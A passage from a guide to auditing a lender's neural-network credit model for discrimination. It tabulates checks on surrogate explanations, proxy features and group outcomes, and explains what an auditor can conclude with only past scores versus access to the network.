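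| Fidelity on held-out rows, separately for each protected group | A good average hides a poor match for a small group |
| Fidelity on rows with one feature shuffled | The surrogate has swapped correlated features or extrapolates badly |
| A test of how well the other features predict each protected one, and importance scores for correlated groups | Several stand-ins share the credit, so each one looks unimportant |
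| Rankings from repeated fits with different random seeds | The order of two features depends on chance |
| Results for planted features that a test network never received | The procedure gives importance to features that a network ignores |
| The change in the network's own output when only the protected feature, or only a suspected stand-in, changes | Both the false accusation and the false clearance |
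| The same test within small subgroups | A feature matters greatly to a few people but has a low average score |
| Approval rates and average scores for each group, taken directly from the network's outputs | Decisions differ between groups even though the network does not use group membership |
| The accuracy of a readable model on the same data | The lender assumes, without evidence, that it needs a complex network |

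The auditor should test the network directly first, because direct tests can correct mistakes in the surrogate that none of its own scores would reveal. If the network doesn't receive the protected feature, the auditor should test likely proxies for that feature, because changing the feature itself would show only that it isn't an input.

Some auditors will have only a file of past scores, as ProPublica did. They can still measure gaps between groups and use Tan and colleagues' test for missing features. They should be careful about comparing the ranking with a list of factors the lender is allowed to use, because the result may reflect how someone drew up the list. In the essay-scoring study, the match with the rubric depended heavily on one researcher's list.

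An auditor with such a file can report that race or postcode helps predict the network's scores. To report that the network uses either, the auditor needs access to the network or reliable documentation of its inputs and calculations.
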